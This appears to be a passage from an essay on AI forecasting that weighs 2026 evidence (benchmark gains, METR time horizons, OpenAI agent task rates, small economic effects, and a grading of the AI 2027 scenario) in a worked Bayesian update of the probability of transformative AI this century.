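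Their view therefore doesn't depend on AI models being weak. Interest in the essay surged when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, which Narayanan and Kapoor found strange. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that readers who were persuaded by GPT-5 may have misunderstood their view. By the same reasoning, a very capable model isn't much evidence against it.

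| Subject | What rapid progress led people to expect by the end of 2026 | What "normal technology" led people to expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and problems with checkable answers | Very fast gains | No firm prediction, and fast gains are allowed | Very fast gains |
| AI research inside AI companies | AI does a large and growing share, and research speeds up | AI helps, but messy work slows it down | AI does a growing share, and people still supply most of the main ideas |
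| Open-ended work elsewhere | AI often matches professionals | AI lags well behind its test scores | AI lags behind |
| The whole economy | Little change yet | Little change yet | Little change yet |

The middle two rows best distinguish the views. The first row is strong evidence against the view that AI would stall, but Narayanan and Kapoor's view never depended on a stall. The last row doesn't distinguish the views much either, because even the boldest forecasters expected the great changes in 2027 or later.

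*AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the essay, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but says this doesn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. That is correct, but it makes the rapid view harder to test, because slow effects in 2026 are then only weak evidence against it.

A fair test has to use all four rows, but both sides tend to prefer the row that suits them. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania counts himself among those who think AI is normal and says they like to look at market indicators. He says the other side listens to people in the industry, and he quotes a critic who points to exponential trends in capability.

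### Puzzles, proofs and research tasks

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles that come without instructions. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all of them, and the leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard setup.

The setup can substantially affect a model's score. OpenAI had earlier raised the score of another model, GPT-5.6, with two settings that let it keep its previous reasoning and condense its records when they got too long. But a rise from under 1% to 70% in eight months without such help is very fast.

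The size of that gain in real terms is much harder to judge. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026) that we can usually tell from test scores which of two models is better, but not by how much. A small rise in a score might reflect a very large gain in ability, or the reverse. For example, even a low success rate at making scientific breakthroughs would transform the world, and a higher one would add relatively little.

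The mathematical results are less open to this objection because mathematicians had cared about the problems long before anyone tested AI on them. In 2026 AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the standard equations for moving fluids always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered million-dollar prizes. Nobody had solved it before, so the answer could not have been in any model's training data.

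*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve economists, cites that result as a sign that AI is already speeding up research. The researchers surveyed in 2023 had expected such a success to take decades, so it supports those who expected fast progress. But a proof is an ideal task for AI, because the question is precise and a computer can often check the answer.

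Most research isn't like that, so figures from inside AI companies are useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, finish its researchers' tasks without help.

| Type of task | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Would take a person two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Would take a person four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

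The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, so the overall success rate can rise just because they delegate a different mix. If they had once given agents one monitoring task for every four coding tasks, and now gave them equal numbers of each, the overall rate would rise from about 36% to 52% even if the agents hadn't improved. OpenAI warned that a shift like this may account for part of the rise, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026).

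In an internal OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a mid-career engineer equipped with a model from 2024. But the researchers responsible for the main stage of training GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with all the central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding assistant. In one case, a researcher's idea worked well only after the assistant suggested a change. Infobae also reports that other researchers complained of low-quality output that needs close checking, and that one had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

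### Long tasks and messy ones

METR, the testing group that investigated Anthropic, measures progress by the length of task an AI can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, timed by how long a human expert takes, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The AI is usually several times faster than the expert. The tasks are mostly in software, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, so a horizon of eight hours doesn't mean AI can do a day's work in any job.

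Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists horizons from 30 seconds for the model behind the original ChatGPT to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's margin of error for the 12-hour figure is 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do some of the hardest tasks in the set. The margin matters less for the long-run trend. Between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and February 2026, the horizon doubled about every four months if the true figure is 5 hours, and about every three months if it is 66.

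However, the same proportional increase in time horizon can be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally easy for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The rise from GPT-4's 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes fell mostly within this easier range, which makes the gains since then look more impressive than the earlier ones.

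METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. AI models did poorly on tasks that needed judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models tried to design new tests of AI, but METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor said the weakness on open-ended tasks didn't surprise him.

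Epoch AI found something similar when it tested six models on tasks from its own work (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on its general index of AI ability. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted this sort of gap, though one small organisation's tasks can't show how common it is.

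Ramez Naam, a futurist who doubts that an intelligence explosion is near, estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that AI succeeds 80% of the time on research tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives task lengths 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam also finds that the length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than those extrapolations imply.

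The 80% standard makes the gap look particularly bad. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, so by a 50% standard they could probably handle tasks of around two hours. Many failures may have little to do with length, since a badly explained task can go wrong in five minutes. But the 80% standard is fair, because people who want to leave a machine alone with their work need it to be reliable.

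If Naam is right about the 16 minutes, task length would have to grow 7,500-fold, or about 13 doublings, to reach tasks that take a person a working year (about 2,000 hours).

| If the length doubles every | AI does year-long tasks, 80% of the time, by about |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2031 |
| 1 year | 2039 |
| 2 years | 2052 |
| 5 years | 2091 |

Naam's criticism is therefore a serious problem for anyone who expects superintelligence in 2028, but a much smaller one for a claim about 2100. Even if progress became fifteen times slower than METR's trend, AI would be able to do year-long tasks this century. The table rests on the assumptions that the doublings continue and that an AI able to do long, well-defined tasks could also choose a good research question. METR's results on judgement are a reason to doubt the second.

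### What has not appeared in the economy

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the economist Jason Furman estimates that building data centres has raised US output by only about 0.3%. He used the Federal Reserve's main economic model to simulate the extra spending on data centres, which had reached 1.3% of output by the third quarter of 2026. About 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output. The simulation leaves out any gain in productivity, so the estimate doesn't measure how useful AI is and would be the same if the data centres did no useful work.

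Adding the stock market boom raises the estimate to 0.6%. Furman stresses that this is one model, not the definitive truth. His remark about productivity is more relevant to the forecast. He believes AI has begun to make workers more productive, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Carollo and colleagues reach much the same conclusion from analysis they mostly finished in June. Productivity growth in the United States has risen in recent years, but most of the rise seems to have come before businesses could have gained much from the new AI tools. They find some effect on early-career workers and on a few narrow occupations. Most companies use AI lightly or not at all. The economists still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity.

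OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine converses like a person, and that "not much about the world changed". People had discussed that test for decades as though major changes would quickly follow. Someone who now says that the world will change once AI can do some particular thing should explain why that milestone would be different.

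If AI revenue kept growing at anywhere near its recent rate, that would be much stronger evidence against the normal technology view than another perfect test score. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's yearly revenue had been growing tenfold a year and had passed $10 billion, about 0.03% of US output. Three more years of such growth would bring it to $10 trillion, roughly 30% of US output today. Well before then, either growth will slow sharply or AI will be an unmistakable part of the economy.

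### How AI 2027 has done so far

AI 2027 is a detailed scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four others published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming at a leading company early in 2027, speeds up AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which a small group of people keeps control.

Kokotajlo already had a good forecasting record. In 2021 he wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year account of the near future. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that someone who didn't check the date could mistake the 2021 piece for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed. Scott Alexander, who wrote that post, also worked on AI 2027, so his praise isn't independent.

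In February 2026 Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 by comparing the actual pace of progress on each measure with the predicted pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. One clear miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, where progress was surprisingly slow and fell short of the 85% score they had expected by the middle of 2025.

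The overall score depends on how the forecasters add up the results. The copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* on the forum LessWrong gives 58–66% when it combines categories of prediction. If every prediction counts separately, the average is 75% and the median 84%. The forecasters think the lower figures are the better guide, which is to their credit, since people who grade their own forecasts usually have reason to prefer the higher ones.

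A pace of 65% delays the scenario by only about 11 to 18 months. The beginning of 2027 was 21 months after publication, and 21 divided by 0.65 is about 32, so events predicted for then move to late 2027. The end of 2027 was 33 months after publication, which becomes about 51 months, or mid-2029. Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow down. Allowing for that, they estimate that the rise to superintelligence would start in mid-2028 and finish in mid-2030.

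The AI Futures Project's forecasters have since changed their dates in both directions. Their new model in December 2025 gave later dates than the old one, but a few months afterwards they moved their own forecasts earlier again. Kokotajlo's central date for automated programming went from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. They said METR's time horizon seemed to be doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than the 5.5 months they had assumed. Kokotajlo also lowered the length of task he thought AI would need to handle from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That second change is based more on judgement than on measurement, but it moves his date earlier by only about half a year at the current rate of doubling.

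By November 2026, people could reach opposite verdicts on the AI 2027 scenario. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its earlier pace and is several months ahead of the scenario. Naam says that the scenario overestimates the length of real tasks AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. Mowshowitz is judging the speed of research, while Naam is judging how independently AI can work. Both could be right if AI helps researchers a great deal but can't replace them.

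The speed is also uncertain. METR puts it between 1.3 and 3 times the earlier pace, and Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that increased spending and other inputs may explain much of the gain.

Graders can shorten such disputes by saying beforehand what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) does this for a 2024 essay that predicted human-level AI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that freely available models would fade, as clearly wrong. It also lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict.

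These grades provide little direct evidence about 2100. Someone whose central date moves from 2029 to 2028 has hardly any reason to change their probability of transformative AI this century. It matters more whether AI has visibly begun to do a growing share of the research, since that is the process that is supposed to produce transformative AI.

### One update with labelled numbers

Davidson's estimates are a convenient starting point because they are based on past research effort and don't take into account what AI systems can do. The estimated chance of human-level AI is 13% by 2060 and 20% by 2100, which leaves 7% for the years between and 80% for later or never. The example below uses human-level AI as a proxy for transformative AI.

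The reader then needs two sets of likelihoods, estimated as if it were still 2021. One is the chance that AI would be about as capable by the end of 2026 as it actually is. The other is the chance that, given that capability, the economy would show little effect by then. These numbers are invented, though each has a reason behind it.

| When transformative AI arrives | Starting probability | Chance of the capability results | Chance of little economic effect | Product | New probability |
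|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2060 | 13% | 50% | 70% | 4.55% | 50% |
| From 2060 to 2100 | 7% | 10% | 95% | 0.67% | 7% |
| Later or never | 80% | 5% | 95% | 3.80% | 42% |

Each product is the starting probability multiplied by the two likelihoods. The products add up to about 9.0%, and the last column is each product divided by that total. The probability of transformative AI by 2100 rises from 20% to about 58%, a Bayes factor of about 5.5.

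Recent progress is weaker evidence than enthusiasts might expect, because results like those of 2026 weren't certain even if transformative AI is coming. If it arrives in 2085, AI could easily have been unimpressive in 2026. The lack of economic effects lowers the probability of transformative AI this century only a little, from about 65% to 58%, because few people expected such effects so soon.

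The final estimate depends mostly on the 5% in the bottom row. A reader who finds it quite plausible that AI would master checkable problems but stay stuck on judgement might say 15% instead, and would end at about 31%. A reader who finds that combination very hard to believe might say 2%, and would end at about 77%. They would disagree despite seeing the same proofs and test scores. Evidence on how far skill at checkable tasks carries over to other tasks could bring their estimates closer, which is why METR's failed test designs deserve as much attention as the Navier–Stokes result.

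The puzzles, the proofs and the research tasks count as one piece of evidence in the table, because the same models produced most of the gains.

### Why the stranger claims gain less

Karnofsky puts the chance that transformative AI would lead to a galaxy-wide civilisation at one in four at least. A reader who uses that minimum would have started with a 5% probability for the galactic claim, and after the update would have a quarter of 58%, or about 14%. The evidence has a Bayes factor of only 3.2 for the galactic claim, compared with 5.5 for transformative AI.

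The more important difference is how far AI progress alone can raise each probability. If AI improves until nobody doubts that it has transformed the world, the reader's probability for the first claim will approach 100%, but their probability for the galactic claim will stop at 25%. To go higher, the reader needs evidence about what happens after transformative AI arrives. A proof about fluids is not evidence about whether a software mind would be conscious or whether a civilisation could keep its values unchanged for a billion years.

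Some recent evidence bears on the steps in between. If AI really has doubled the pace of research at one company, that is evidence for the feedback loop that forecasts of explosive growth depend on. AI's small effects on the wider economy so far fit the view that slow tasks will hold growth back. Neither piece of evidence is strong yet, because the first comes mostly from a report with its best evidence removed and the second covers only the first few years.

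### Expecting to be convinced later

Many people grew more worried about AI after they used GPT-4 in 2023. In an essay that year, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith says this makes sense if they hadn't expected AI to get so much better so soon, or if they learned something else they hadn't expected, but not if they could see the improvement coming, because then they should already have taken it into account.

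The reasoning follows from the rules of probability. Your credence today has to equal the average of the credences you might hold later, each weighted by how likely you are to end up holding it. So:

credence now ≥ (chance of being convinced later) × (credence you would then have)

A reader might give transformative AI a 10% chance this century, but also think there is a 50% chance that AI will run whole research projects by 2035, and accept that they would raise their estimate to 80% if it did. Their estimate today should then be at least 0.5 × 80%, or 40%. To keep the 10%, they would have to think such AI is less likely by 2035 or explain why it wouldn't convince them.

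The same rule applies to enthusiasts. Someone might give transformative AI this century a 70% chance, but also think that progress has a 50% chance of stalling by 2035 and that they would drop to 20% if it did. Even if they would rise to 100% otherwise, the average is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 100%, or 60%, so 70% is too high.

Carlsmith wrote about the danger from AI with aims of its own, but the argument applies to any forecast that people expect to take seriously once it "looks real". It works only if they will be convinced by evidence. If they expect to be swayed by a startling demonstration, or by friends who have changed their minds, they have a reason to be careful in 2035 but no reason to raise their credence now. To check whether evidence would convince them, they can write down today which results would persuade them and why.

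### Things that were science fiction in 2021

In 2021, most people would have called it science fiction to predict that within five years a machine would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or that programmers would leave one to do several hours of work unsupervised. Both have happened, so anyone who dismissed such predictions because of how they sounded should trust that reaction less now.

By the earlier arithmetic, a reader who thinks that 20% of real developments and 95% of failed predictions sound like science fiction should lower a 20% credence in a prediction to 5% if it sounds like science fiction. If the events since 2021 persuade the reader that the share for real developments is more like 60%, the same credence falls only to about 14%, so the objection is still some evidence against the prediction but is no longer close to decisive.

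It is easy to conclude too much from this inference because it starts from things that came true, which was also Yudkowsky's mistake. Nobody made a list in 2021 of everything that sounded like science fiction and then checked it in 2026. Such a list would have included molecular assemblers and digital people, neither of which exists. The successes also come mostly from one technology, so they are closer to one surprise than to a dozen independent ones.

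In 2021 a sceptic might have found it absurd that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem by 2026, and equally absurd that it would have visibly transformed the American economy by then. The sceptic would have been wrong about the mathematics but right about the economy. These five years are therefore a good reason to stop dismissing claims about what software will be able to do. They are a much weaker reason to believe claims about what the world will look like afterwards, because people who found those claims absurd have mostly been right so far.
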